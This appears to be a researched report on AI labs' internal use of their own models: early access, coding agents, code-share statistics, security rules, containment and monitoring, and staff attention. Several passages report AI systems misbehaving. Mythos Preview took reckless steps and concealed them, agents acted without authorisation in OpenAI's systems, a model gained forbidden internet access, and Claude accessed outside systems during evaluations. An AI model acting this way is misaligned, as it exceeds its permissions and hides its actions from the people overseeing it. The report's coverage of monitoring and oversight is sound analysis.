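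Some researchers already expected labs to hold models back for commercial reasons. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 participants gave a clear view on what labs would do with models capable of AI research. Half expected labs to keep them internal, and 20% expected public release. Some thought secrecy would speed up a lab's own research. One expected labs to keep a large model back, partly because rivals might *distil* it (train their own models on its answers), and to sell cheaper models distilled from it. Participants also thought the need for revenue, leaks and a culture of boasting about new capabilities would work against secrecy.

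The Axios report is limited evidence because its sources are anonymous and "many employees" could mean a small minority of two large workforces. Still, the public has seen some of what unreleased models can do. Mills cites an Anthropic mathematician who used one to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that new safety requirements could slow releases, which would lengthen the gap between internal use and release. But Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security work. This suggests that staff may not get new models long before customers do, since a model too dangerous to sell may also be too dangerous to give to every engineer. Labs could also sell products built on a model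 without giving access to the model itself. Customers would then get some of the benefit, while staff could still use the model as they liked.

### Whether staff gain much from the head start

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, has disputed that Mythos gave Anthropic an unusual internal boost. Anthropic's own account offers some support for his view. In the first weeks of internal use, staff made several claims that Mythos Preview had delivered a major research contribution on its own, but these did not hold up when the company investigated them, according to system card passages collected in the forum post *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*.

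In the same passages, Anthropic credits the advances behind Mythos Preview to human researchers, who had no significant help from the AI models of the time. This leaves open how much staff gained from using the model once it existed. Anthropic also admitted that this was the evidence it could least substantiate in public, because the details are sensitive.

In Anthropic's staff poll from March 2026, the median of 130 respondents estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would with no AI, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. The value of the head start is smaller, because it is the difference between Mythos Preview and the models that customers already had. If, hypothetically, those models would have tripled output, then early access to Mythos Preview raised it by only a further third.

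Mythos Preview may also have been ahead of the trend in coding for ordinary reasons. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggests that the result might be a fluke, or that Anthropic had been behind on a broad index of capabilities and caught up. Anthropic might also have used an unusual amount of computing power for training. Mythos costs about five times as much to use, which suggests it is about five times as large. In that case the improvement was real, but Anthropic can't repeat it with every model. A model that size also takes up more of the lab's scarce chips each time an employee uses it.

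A head start also helps only if staff use it. If the gap *g* is six weeks, a team that needs two weeks to start using a new model has four weeks of work with it before customers can begin, while a team that needs eight weeks has none. Customers also take time to start using the model after release, so the lag defined at the start of this report is *g* + *c* − *s*, where *c* and *s* are the times customers and staff take to reach a given level of use. If customers take ten weeks and staff take two, the lag is 14 weeks, six of which come from early access.

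Staff can probably adopt a new model faster than a new tool. OpenAI's lawyers and recruiters were still barely using Codex nine months after its release, but someone who already works with a coding agent can often switch to a new model in the same program. Anthropic released the Mythos Preview card six weeks after staff got access to the model. In a passage quoted in the forum post *Claude Mythos Preview system card*, Anthropic wrote that it had come to use the model "quite broadly", often with more permissions and less supervision than earlier models. If Willison's guess is right, the July rise at OpenAI is another example of quick uptake.

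Early versions can also be harder to work with. In rare cases, Anthropic saw Mythos Preview take reckless steps to finish difficult tasks, and earlier versions occasionally seemed to hide that they had done so. Staff therefore have to check the work more carefully, which uses up some of the time they save. OpenAI's new safeguards also paused any Astra work that did not yet comply. OpenAI introduced them less than four weeks before customers began to get the model, so staff had little time to use it freely before the release unless they had started in July.

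## Why labs may adopt faster: coding tools built for their own engineers

Staff get the most from a new model when they already have a coding agent to run it in. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the engineers who build the agents also use them in their own work. This could speed up adoption, because an engineer who runs into a fault may work near someone who can fix it.

### How Claude Code and Codex began

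Claude Code started as a side project of Boris Cherny, an engineer in an experimental division of Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026). He thought models could already do far more than the available tools allowed. Station F's *Boris Cherny, Anthropic* (2026), a write-up of a talk he gave to start-ups, reports that within a month he had built a bare command-line program that sent requests to Claude and could write and change code.

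Cherny gave Claude Code to his team about two days after the first prototype. In the interview transcript *Inside Claude Code with its creator Boris Cherny*, he recalls coming in the next day, finding the engineer opposite him already coding with it, and protesting that it wasn't ready.

Others were slower to see the tool's value. An early internal post about it got two likes, according to *Boris Cherny on Claude Code*, a set of notes on a podcast interview. But over the following months, so many engineers across the company started using it that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, asked Cherny whether he was forcing them to.

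Anthropic released Claude Code to customers as a research preview in February 2025, and according to the podcast notes, it took months to catch on outside the company. Staff therefore started earlier than customers and probably also adopted it faster. The length of the head start is uncertain because the accounts differ on when it began. The notes date the prototype to summer 2024, about half a year before the release. According to Station F, Cherny joined Anthropic only at the end of 2024, which would make the head start a month or two. Bloomberg's statement that engineers flocked to the internal tool "for months" fits the earlier date better.

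OpenAI's engineers also use Codex to build Codex, which gained a cloud version in May 2025. In *OpenAI built an AI coding agent* (2025), a repost of an Ars Technica article, product lead Alexander Embiricos said he thought "the vast majority of Codex is built by Codex", though this was an impression, not a measurement. Every's *Transcript* of an interview with the Codex team adds that the whole team and some of OpenAI's researchers use the Codex app, and that the team designs it around the habits that seem to make people most productive. By December 2025, more than 92% of technical staff used Codex, according to a talk OpenAI hosted. Codex also reviewed every internal *pull request* (a proposed change to the company's shared code).

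### From staff use to better tools and models

Anthropic's staff try new features before customers do. The company calls this "ant-fooding", a play on *dogfooding* (a company's use of its own product), according to Every's *Transcript* of an interview with the Claude Code team. The team decides which prototypes staff should test and how good each one must be before they do. Several features began as team members' own ideas, including the to-do list and *sub-agents* (extra agents that take on part of a job).

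Changes then follow quickly. In a post about its sales staff, Anthropic says it ships product changes every 24 to 48 hours. That is the pace for changes in general, and Anthropic doesn't say how long a typical fault lasts. Customers also get the improvements, so fast repair alone doesn't put staff ahead. Staff have an advantage because the team is more likely to notice the problems they run into. A tool that its builders use all day will tend to suit large, modern codebases and confident programmers, and may suit a hospital's billing office much less well.

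Staff use can also show what the next model should learn. According to Station F, Cherny's team was assigned to find products that would generate signals for improving the models. Anthropic now measures how often Claude Code sessions succeed without corrections from staff, for tasks of different difficulty. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate was 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. An AI model judged success, and the mix of tasks can change from month to month, but such figures show where engineers still have to step in. Anthropic also found 129 moments in its researchers' sessions when someone had taken a wrong turn, and used them to test whether newer models would choose a better next step.

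When a model frustrates its staff, a lab can improve the model directly, whereas an ordinary customer can only complain to the supplier or switch. However, none of these accounts shows how much any particular model gained this way.

One team at OpenAI went further and wrote no code by hand for five months. Lopopolo's *Harness engineering* describes how the team used Codex to build an internal product with about a million lines of code, including tests and documentation. The team chose this rule to force itself to build whatever the agent needed to work well. It estimates that the job took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand. Nobody built the same product by hand for comparison, and a new product is easier for an agent than an old system that thousands of people depend on. Still, building what an agent needs is the complementary investment that most firms put off. A lab has a stronger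 reason to make it, because the lab can also use what the team learns in a product it sells.

### Connection to private code and systems

Some ordinary firms struggle to connect an AI assistant to their own systems. In a July 2025 post, Anthropic described how its teams had connected Claude Code to Anthropic's internal systems.

- New data scientists gave it the team's whole codebase. It read the files in which teams describe how their code works, and explained which sources supply the data for each dashboard.
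- Security engineers gave it error reports and internal documents during incidents. Problems that used to take 10 to 15 minutes of reading took about a third of that.
- When a computing cluster stopped accepting new work, engineers showed it screenshots of their dashboards. It guided them through the menus until they found that the cluster had run out of network addresses, which saved 20 minutes during an outage.
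- Lawyers built a prototype "phone tree" that directs colleagues to the right lawyer.

By 2026 engineers were giving Claude more direct access. In one case, after a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude some text about the incident and access to the cluster. Claude tested settings one by one, found the debugging option that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates it would normally have taken two to three days.

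These stories come from the company selling the product, and Anthropic says its longer guide drew on interviews with "power users". Some numbers are also generous. The July post claims an 80% cut in research time for staff whose searching fell from an hour to 10 to 20 minutes, but at 20 minutes the cut is only two-thirds.

An agent with access to a team's files can still lack information it needs. In Anthropic's (2025) study of how its own staff work, one engineer said the biggest obstacle was the "cold start problem". He had a great deal of knowledge about his team's code that Claude lacked by default, and doing the job himself was often quicker than explaining it all. Teams can write this knowledge down once for everyone, as OpenAI's staff do with skills, but writing it takes time.

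Customers can also connect Claude Code or Codex to their own systems once their security and legal departments agree, so the lab's advantage there is mostly saved time. But outsiders can't buy a model trained on a lab's private code. Google's internal coding platform, Cider, runs a version of Gemini that the company trained on its own technical data, according to Sakshi Post's *Google Tells Staff to Get Approval Before Using External AI Coding Tools*. Android Authority's *Skeptical of AI-coded software?* (2026), which relays a report by The Information, says Google plans more coding models for internal use only and can't release models trained on its private code. Such a model should know the company's own libraries and conventions, which would ease the cold start problem. Many Google engineers still wanted Claude instead.

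### How much of the code AI writes

Companies often cite the share of their code that AI writes as a measure of how far they have adopted AI. Most of the Anthropic figures below come from *When AI builds itself*. The 65% figure comes from ZenML's *Building and Operating Claude Code with AI Agents at Scale* (2026), a summary of a talk by Anthropic staff. Google's figures come from its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and its finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, as reported by Sakshi Post and Android Authority. To *merge* code means to accept it into the shared codebase.

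| Company and date | Share | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before February 2025 | Low single digits | Lines merged into production code that Anthropic can attribute to Claude |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Over 80% | The same |
| Anthropic's leaders, public estimates | 90% or more | Also includes scripts and experimental code |
| Anthropic, 2026 | 65% | Pull requests for its products that one agent, Claude Tag, gets merged |
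| Google, October 2024 | 25% | Not stated |
| Google, mid-2025 | Over 30% | Not stated |
| Google, February 2026 | About half | Not stated |

Anthropic's 80% and 90% figures can both be true if the first covers only merged production code and the second covers all code. In a made-up month, engineers merge 1,000 lines of production code, and the company's records credit Claude with 820 of them, or 82%. Staff also produce 1,000 lines of short-lived scripts and experiments, and Claude writes 980 of those. Claude's share of all 2,000 lines is 90%.

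The lower figure probably understates Claude's share. Anthropic's records miss some lines Claude wrote, and the lines not credited to Claude include code that other programs generate automatically. In the same example, 180 production lines are not credited to Claude. If Claude wrote 40 of them and other programs generated 80, people wrote only 60 of the 1,000 lines by hand.

The 65% figure measures something different, so it doesn't show that Anthropic's share has fallen. It counts a one-line pull request the same as a thousand-line one, and it includes only the requests that Claude Tag completes, not changes that engineers made with Claude Code.

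Neither the 80% nor the 90% figure measures productivity. An engineer who used to write 100 lines a day might still write 100 while Claude adds 400. Claude's share would be 80%, but the engineer would have saved no time on the original work, and the extra code might be worth little. Anthropic says that the eightfold rise in code merged per engineer almost certainly overstates the real gain. Some of the extra code is also for tasks that nobody would have done otherwise. In Anthropic's August 2025 survey, staff estimated that such tasks made up 27% of their Claude-assisted work. These included useful things such as dashboards and small repairs, but engineers had presumably left them undone because other work mattered more.

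Writing code is also only part of an engineer's job. If coding takes a third of the week and AI writes 100% of the code, the engineer can do at most 1.5 times as much work. Google's figures suggest a similar gap between AI's share of the code and the productivity gain. When Pichai put that share at over 30%, Google estimated the gain at 10%, although it is unclear how it arrived at that figure.

Amazon has moved away from judging engineers by how much they use AI. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook*, reports that its revised guidelines for software engineers put results for customers ahead of AI use.

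The share is more useful as a measure of depth, if a company counts it the same way each time. Anthropic's rise from low single digits to over 80% in about 15 months reflects a real change in how its engineers work. Comparisons between companies are much less reliable. Google's "about half" could cover new code or all code, and could include accepted autocomplete suggestions as well as lines that an agent wrote alone. Google was probably behind Anthropic in early 2026, but the figures can't show by how much.

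### When a rival's tool is better

An in-house coding tool can also slow a lab down if the lab keeps its staff on it while a competitor sells a better one, as happened at Google. In June 2025 Megan Kacholia, a vice-president of engineering, told software engineers to rely on in-house models for coding, according to Sakshi Post. Storyboard18's *One year of Google's work done in an hour by Claude Code* (2026) reports that by January 2026 Google allowed Claude Code only for open-source projects.

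The same article describes a public test by Jaana Dogan, a principal engineer at Google. She gave Claude Code a three-paragraph description of a system for coordinating several AI agents, which her team had worked on for a year without agreeing on a design. In an hour, it produced a working prototype close to the design Google had reached. Dogan called the result a "toy version". She knew by then what to ask for, which her team had not known at the start, so comparing an hour with a year exaggerates the tool's speed. Still, she was praising a rival's tool that she couldn't use on most of her own work.

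Google made exceptions that let some teams in DeepMind, its AI research division, use Claude for coding. Business Today's *Google engineers turn to Anthropic’s Claude Code amid internal challenges* relays a Bloomberg report that employees considered Google's models weaker than Claude for coding, and that Google's own tools were scattered under different names. The exceptions annoyed engineers elsewhere in the company. Shopifreaks' *Google DeepMind engineers are allowed to use Claude for coding* (2026), a second-hand newsletter account, says that one proposal was to take Claude away from everyone, and that several DeepMind engineers reportedly threatened to leave over it.

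Google's leaders seem to have agreed that they were behind. In a leaked memo, co-founder Sergey Brin wrote that the company "must urgently bridge the gap in agentic execution". Android Authority reports that a new team set out to build better coding models, while Google tracked staff use of its internal tools and required staff to attend training. A spokesperson described "tremendous adoption" of those tools. Because Google was pressing staff to use them, that adoption is weak evidence of whether engineers would have chosen them.

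In September 2026 Google opened Claude Opus 5 to engineers across the company, according to Infobae's *Por qué Google permitirá que sus empleados usen Claude* (2026). Each engineer has a quota and can use it only inside Antigravity, Google's development program. Gemini remains the main model. So for about 15 months after Kacholia's email, most Google engineers had little or no access to a tool that any small software company could buy.

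Amazon changed course sooner. Futurism's *Amazon Admits Its Flagship AI Coding Tool Isn't Good Enough* describes a November 2025 memo in which the company steered staff to Kiro, its own coding tool, and said it would not support additional outside tools. Employees complained, partly because Amazon sold customers access to Claude Code while restricting its use at work. About half a year later, Amazon gave them Claude Code and promised Codex for the following week. A spokesperson said 83% of Amazon's engineers were using Kiro.

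These companies made their rules because staff who use the house tool show its builders what to fix, as Amazon argued in its memo. If the best engineers all switch to a rival, the company loses its most demanding testers. But a ban also hides how far the tool is behind its rivals. Infobae points out that when Google's engineers can choose between Gemini and Claude, their choices show where Gemini needs work.

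Labs also face a legal risk that few ordinary firms do, because the terms of service of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forbid customers to use a model's output to build a competing system. This affects Meta, which trains its own models. The Decoder's *Meta restricts use of Claude Code and Codex*, which relays The Information's reporting on internal documents, says that Meta limited both tools to keep their output out of its training data, since training on it could amount to distilling a rival's model. Meta also temporarily halted some work with the tools, and it is developing its own assistant, MetaCode, partly to cut costs. Business Today's *Meta restricts employee access to Anthropic Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex* adds that engineers in the Applied AI team need approval to use the rival tools. It is unclear whether this requirement applies to other teams, and Meta had not confirmed it.

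A lab whose staff prefer a rival's coding tool has to wait for the rival's releases and pay its prices, much like any other customer. The lab's lawyers may also restrict use of the tool for the most useful work, such as writing the code that trains the lab's models. Staff get free use and early access only for the lab's own tool, which they like less. In-house tools are therefore a strong reason to expect fast adoption at Anthropic and OpenAI, whose coding agents engineers at other companies ask for, and a much weaker reason at Google or Meta.

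## What slows labs: security rules on models, code and data

Security rules often prevent a lab's staff from using the company's best model on whatever files they choose, as the case for fast adoption assumes they can. Because a lab's code and models are worth stealing, and its newest models can do damage if they act outside their instructions, labs restrict AI use in ways that most other companies don't.

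Some of a lab's security rules, called *access rules*, limit what AI tools can reach, such as secret code, research data and model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. Other rules, called *containment rules*, limit where the lab's own strongest models can run and what they can connect to. Ordinary firms also have access rules, and enforcing them is part of the security review that delays their AI projects. Few of these firms need containment rules, because they buy models that the developer has already tested.

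### What agents can reach

Because of the cold start problem, a coding agent has to learn about the company's systems as it works, by reading files, trying things and looking at the results. Suppose a training run starts giving worse results overnight, and a researcher asks an agent to find out why. The agent reads the run's logs, compares yesterday's code with today's, and notices that a colleague has switched to a newer version of an outside library. It looks up the library's release notes online, finds that one setting now works differently, and proposes a fix.

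Access rules can interrupt this work. If the computing cluster blocks outgoing internet traffic, the agent can't read the release notes and has to test the library's settings one by one. Companies may also restrict a secret project's files to the people working on it. If the colleague made the change in another team's restricted files, the agent can't see it and may misidentify the cause. The researcher can fetch the notes or ask the other team, but waiting for this uses up much of the time the agent would have saved. Staff can also store copies of common documentation inside the cluster, though someone has to choose them and keep them up to date.

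A lab that uses its own model does not have to worry about an outside supplier seeing its files, which is one reason other companies have data rules. But it still needs to separate projects and block some network traffic to protect against hackers, dishonest employees and agents that go beyond their instructions. An agent with access to every project would be a particularly valuable target, because an attacker who took control of it could read all of them.

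Anthropic tightened its access rules in early April 2026, in a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data. It also set its clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default and retired some internal services shared across teams. These steps make model weights harder to steal, but they also make it harder for AI agents to gather context.

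One reason for the effort, Anthropic says, was that its staff's use of autonomous agents had outgrown its older access controls and monitoring. It also worried that well-resourced attackers would target its Mythos model. The company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers left model training to work on safeguards. Product teams stopped developing most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their previous work.

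Anthropic hasn't published how much the new limits slowed its agents, but the limits probably had little effect on most everyday coding. A programmer fixing a web page needs neither model weights nor customer data. Claude accounted for over 80% of Anthropic's merged code in May, about a month after the effort began. The rules probably matter most to the people who train models, because they work closest to the weights and secret methods. Their speed also matters most for AI progress, so a company-wide average could hide a serious delay.

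These limits are likely to cover more research. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has set up highly restricted clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. It plans to move more research into similar environments to protect its algorithmic secrets, the training methods a rival could copy. Agents can work well in such a cluster if everything they need is inside it, but staff have to bring in the files and software first. Agents can help with that too, and Claude is already helping Anthropic write its own replacements for outside software.

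### Where the strongest models can run

Containment rules became much stricter during 2026, mostly because agents at the labs had acted without authorisation. Before the summer, OpenAI had restricted a general-purpose model that could work on its own for very long periods. A small number of staff were using it under monitoring. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company paused access after the model took unwanted actions that earlier tests had not anticipated. It then built a monitor that can halt a session and ask the user to check it. OpenAI made the first version "deliberately conservative" and has since tuned it to interrupt less often. Each false alarm reduces the model's main benefit, which is that people can leave it alone for hours.

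On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had acted without authorisation in its research systems. It shut down the container service used for training, which runs programs in isolated spaces, and later restored it with many more restrictions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company paused research cluster runs where a frontier model could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume. OpenAI also stopped RL training on its latest models intended for release and put its largest planned RL run on hold.

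On 7 August, OpenAI restricted use of its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), Astra could then run only in isolated environments with restricted access to networks and tools, and OpenAI paused internal work that did not yet comply. The company also strengthened the encryption of model weights. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told a security conference that week that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

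Work that meets the rules also needs more computing power. OpenAI now runs automated monitors on every use of Astra that involves tools, and estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power the monitored work needs. On a fixed number of chips, that leaves about 17% less for the work itself (20 ÷ 120), though OpenAI says the overhead varies a great deal between workloads. When a monitor raises its most serious type of alert, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

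OpenAI stopped work again in September, after a research model gained internet access it should not have had. The company paused training of its most capable models and much of their internal use, then restarted on 1 October, 11 days later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI now believes it should "conduct frontier model training with no internet access", as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. It plans to keep internet access blocked until it has adequate safeguards.

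Anthropic also paused work several times. In April it froze all changes to its production RL environments (the tasks and scoring used to train a model) for roughly a month. It was producing environments faster than it could check them. During the freeze it flagged over 10% of them for problems such as broken tasks. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had accessed outside systems without authorisation during evaluations. It then paused its higher-risk RL environments and outside hacking evaluations of unreleased models. In October it restricted live internet access in all internal evaluations, and dropped some public evaluations or moved them offline, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*.

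The longest delay was at Anthropic. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the company put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Dario Amodei said no specific incident or concern had prompted the decision.

| Restriction | Start | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: staff use of the long-running model | Before July 2026 | Limited access restored several weeks before 20 July |
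| OpenAI: RL training of its latest models intended for release | After 20 July | Resumed after two weeks |
| OpenAI: its largest planned RL run | Summer | Restarted on 28 August |
| OpenAI: Astra work that did not meet the new rules | 7 August | Some workloads still paused on 18 August |
| OpenAI: training and much internal use of its most capable models | 20 September | Resumed on 1 October, with no internet access in training |
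| Anthropic: higher-risk RL environments | Summer | Most RL running again by 31 August |
| Anthropic: live internet in internal evaluations | October | Restricted until safeguards prove reliable |
| Anthropic: initial training of its next model | November | Planned for January 2027 |

OpenAI gave the 28 August restart date in *Path to Astra* (2026), where it also said it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

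### Where OpenAI's computing power went

When the Astra restrictions took effect, the computing power used by Astra-class models in a set of RL workloads fell 59.2%, while the amount used by other models rose 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. OpenAI didn't publish the underlying amounts, but these percentages are enough to work out each group's share.

Let *A* be Astra's allocation before the restrictions and *B* the allocation of all other models. Astra lost 0.592*A*, and the others gained 0.172*B*. If the gain was 85% of the loss, then 0.172*B* = 0.85 × 0.592*A*, so *B* is about 2.9 times *A*. In the table, the total before the restrictions is set to 100.

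| | Before | Week after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5 | 10.4 | −15.1 |
| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 | +12.8 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 | −2.3 |

The restrictions moved a good deal of computing power to other work and left very little idle. OpenAI says this fits anecdotal reports that researchers found other uses for the chips. For example, a researcher who had planned to test a new training method on Astra might have tried it on an older model or run a different experiment sooner. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), restrictions on one model may shift computing power to other research without slowing development overall.

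The figures don't show whether research slowed, because they measure chip use, not results. An experiment on an older model may be nearly as useful as one on Astra, or it may have to be repeated later because the method works differently at Astra's level. OpenAI's largest planned RL run was also on hold that week. The company could therefore have kept almost all its chips busy while its most important work was delayed, which would fit its statement that meeting the new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

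The total of 100 was also not a normal level, because the shutdown on 20 July had already sharply reduced computing power for RL training. OpenAI describes the August drop in Astra's allocation as a further decline. Most of Astra's computing power between 20 July and 6 August went to testing safety and security fixes, so part of the August drop may reflect fewer of those tests, with little loss of ordinary research. The figures also exclude the first, longest stage of training and the coding agents that researchers use all day.

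The July shutdown and the August restrictions had different effects, probably because they differed in scope. In July OpenAI shut down a service that its training runs depended on, so researchers could not get around the problem by switching models. In August they could, since the new rules applied mainly to Astra. A lab that wanted to slow its research would therefore have to limit shared systems or total computing power, because staff can respond to restrictions on a single model by moving to the next best.

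Some of OpenAI's other measures kept rising through these weeks. The median researcher's use of coding agents roughly quadrupled between July and mid-August. The number of experiments per active experimenter in August was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. Neither figure shows how much more researchers would have done without the restrictions, and OpenAI's computing power has also grown a lot since 2025. Still, the restrictions didn't stop staff from adopting agents.

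The September pause is a harder test because it covered internal use as well as training. The median researcher's use was far higher in September than in August, even though the pause took up the last third of the month. Researchers may have moved to less capable models during the pause, as they did in August. Most of September's use may also have come before the pause.

### Whether the rules will tighten as models improve

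OpenAI's containment rules depend on a model's capabilities. By mid-August the company required monitoring of RL training and evaluations with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra. The strictest security rules apply to Astra and to all work on hacking. Later flagship models will presumably be at least as capable as Astra, so rules introduced for one exceptional model would become standard.

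Monitoring may also become less reliable. OpenAI's monitors check a model's reasoning as well as its actions, but anonymous sources familiar with the debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic told Mills that the newest models show less of their reasoning. If monitors have less reasoning to check, a lab has to rely more on isolation, which gives its agents less context. Some insiders think the problems can be fixed.

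There are also good reasons to think the burden will fall. Much of the delay in August came from moving workloads into new, more secure environments, which a lab has to build only once and can use from the start for its next model. Labs also have strong commercial reasons to resume quickly. Of OpenAI's two pauses on training, one lasted only two weeks and the other only 11 days. Mathur reports that Amodei considers six weeks a substantial delay when leading American labs are often only a few months apart. A lab that pauses while its rivals continue could lose much of its lead.

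The evidence so far doesn't show which effect is stronger. The most recent delay is also the longest, and Anthropic chose it without an incident forcing it to. Amodei has said he will extend it if he isn't satisfied with progress by January, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. The delay applies to training a new model, while smaller research projects continue. Staff can still use existing models, so the delay could slow Anthropic's progress without reducing how much its staff use AI.

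Limits on the newest models mainly reduce the head start that staff get from early access. Staff who lose access to the strongest model can use another, which is usually at least as good as what customers can buy, and they may still have unlimited use of it. Anthropic has limited internal use of one model while it finishes testing. When a newly trained model advances the company's capabilities, Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using it to help develop more powerful models, so that researchers have time to examine it.

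The length of tasks that models can complete has recently doubled every four months. At that pace, a 14-day wait would set researchers back only slightly, because the models they used would handle tasks about 8% shorter than the newest ones could. Amodei has proposed that the law require a much longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days. The newest models could then handle tasks 1.4 to 1.7 times as long as those handled by the models researchers could use to build the next generation.

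A wait of that length could also let customers use a model in their work before the lab's own researchers can. Selected partners got Mythos Preview six weeks after Anthropic's staff did. If a 60-day wait had started when staff got access, the partners would have had the model for 18 days before Anthropic could use it to develop a successor. But Amodei also wants mandatory independent testing, which might have delayed the release to partners.

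## What slows labs: working habits and limited human attention

Even where security rules let staff use the best model on all their files, people still have to decide which tasks to hand over and then check the results. They choose tasks partly out of habit, which changes with practice. Checking takes up part of every working day, and more agents produce more work to check.

### What staff kept for themselves

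Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, when Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were its most capable models. On average, respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier. Yet more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work to it.

Both answers can be true, because engineers can use Claude on a task without handing the task over. An engineer who asks Claude to explain a file, writes a change with its help and then tests every line has used Claude throughout without delegating the work. Respondents may also have read "fully delegate" differently, some as no checking at all and others as only light checking.

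The 0–20% answer also covers a wide range. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* offered five 20-point bands when it asked staff how much work they would delegate a year later. If the question about current work used the same bands, as the results suggest, the lowest one includes both people who delegated nothing and people who delegated a day's work each week.

Many of the reasons staff gave were about the effort of checking Claude's work. One person found Claude "absolutely amazing" when checking the work took much less effort than doing it. A chart is easy to check by looking at it, but a change to how servers share their load may look right and fail only under heavy traffic. Staff also handed over tasks that were self-contained, low-stakes or boring. They kept strategic thinking, and design decisions that depended on "taste" or on knowing how the company works.

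Some reasons for not using Claude had little to do with its abilities. One person didn't use it for tasks of under ten minutes. Another said they were less likely to use Claude the more excited they were about a task, a preference that free access and skilled colleagues don't change.

Trust grew with practice, though. One engineer compared this to using Google Maps, at first only on unfamiliar routes and eventually on the daily commute. The transcripts fit this account. Between February and August, the longest run of actions Claude took without human input rose from an average of 9.8 to 21.2, while the average number of messages people sent per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1. Claude also improved over those months, so it is unclear how much of the change came from habit.

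The respondents were probably keener on Claude than most of their colleagues. About half answered a post on internal chat channels, and the rest were the 31% who replied out of 207 people contacted directly. Their answers were also not anonymous. The low figure for delegation is more convincing because these people had good reason to praise Claude and still did most of their work themselves.

The study reflects how people worked when it was done. By May 2026 Claude was writing most of Anthropic's merged code, and one employee quoted in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* hadn't written any for about five months. So the habit of writing code by hand seems to have delayed Anthropic's staff by months, not years. The figures don't show that engineers also lost the habit of checking code, because an engineer can let Claude write every line and still read them all.

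### Agents that wait for people

Anthropic's next staff study, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, October 2026), put more weight on human attention, which it called "the bottleneck for agent output". According to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, two of the four authors are economists at Anthropic, Wilmers is a professor at MIT and Catipon works for the software company Atlassian. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports that the study used employment records, data on AI use, staff surveys and interviews with 17 employees.

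By August 2026, interactive agents at Anthropic, meaning those that an employee directs, were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Agent hours had passed staff hours only in March, according to Financial Express, and in the research organisations the ratio had reached 19 to one.

Claude spends around 80% of interactive session time waiting for human input, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older*. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, instead reports that waiting for people accounts for 80% of session *delays*. In a 100-minute session with 50 minutes of delays, that would mean 40 minutes of waiting for a person rather than 80. TechRadar's version is more likely to be right, because the Russian business outlet Inc. Russia also describes the figure as a share of session time. Hochstein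 (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, a blog post about the study, also says that the agents spend more time waiting than working.

The two figures are hard to combine without knowing whether the six agent hours include waiting. If they do, agents were active for only about 1.2 hours per staff hour (20% of six), and if they don't, sessions were open for about 30 hours per staff hour. Wilmers and colleagues write of hours "worked" by agents, which suggests that the six hours exclude waiting. The waiting share also depends heavily on whether it includes nights. An agent that finishes at six in the evening and gets its next instruction at nine in the morning has waited 15 hours, all outside the working day.

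Staff also spend more of their sessions managing agents. Wilmers and colleagues call this "meta-work", which includes building tools that show what agents are doing and monitoring chains of automated tasks. It rose from 10% to 22% of interactive sessions, according to Inc. Russia, but these figures don't measure how much of an employee's week it takes up. The increase could be temporary if the tools later save time, or lasting if every new agent needs supervision.

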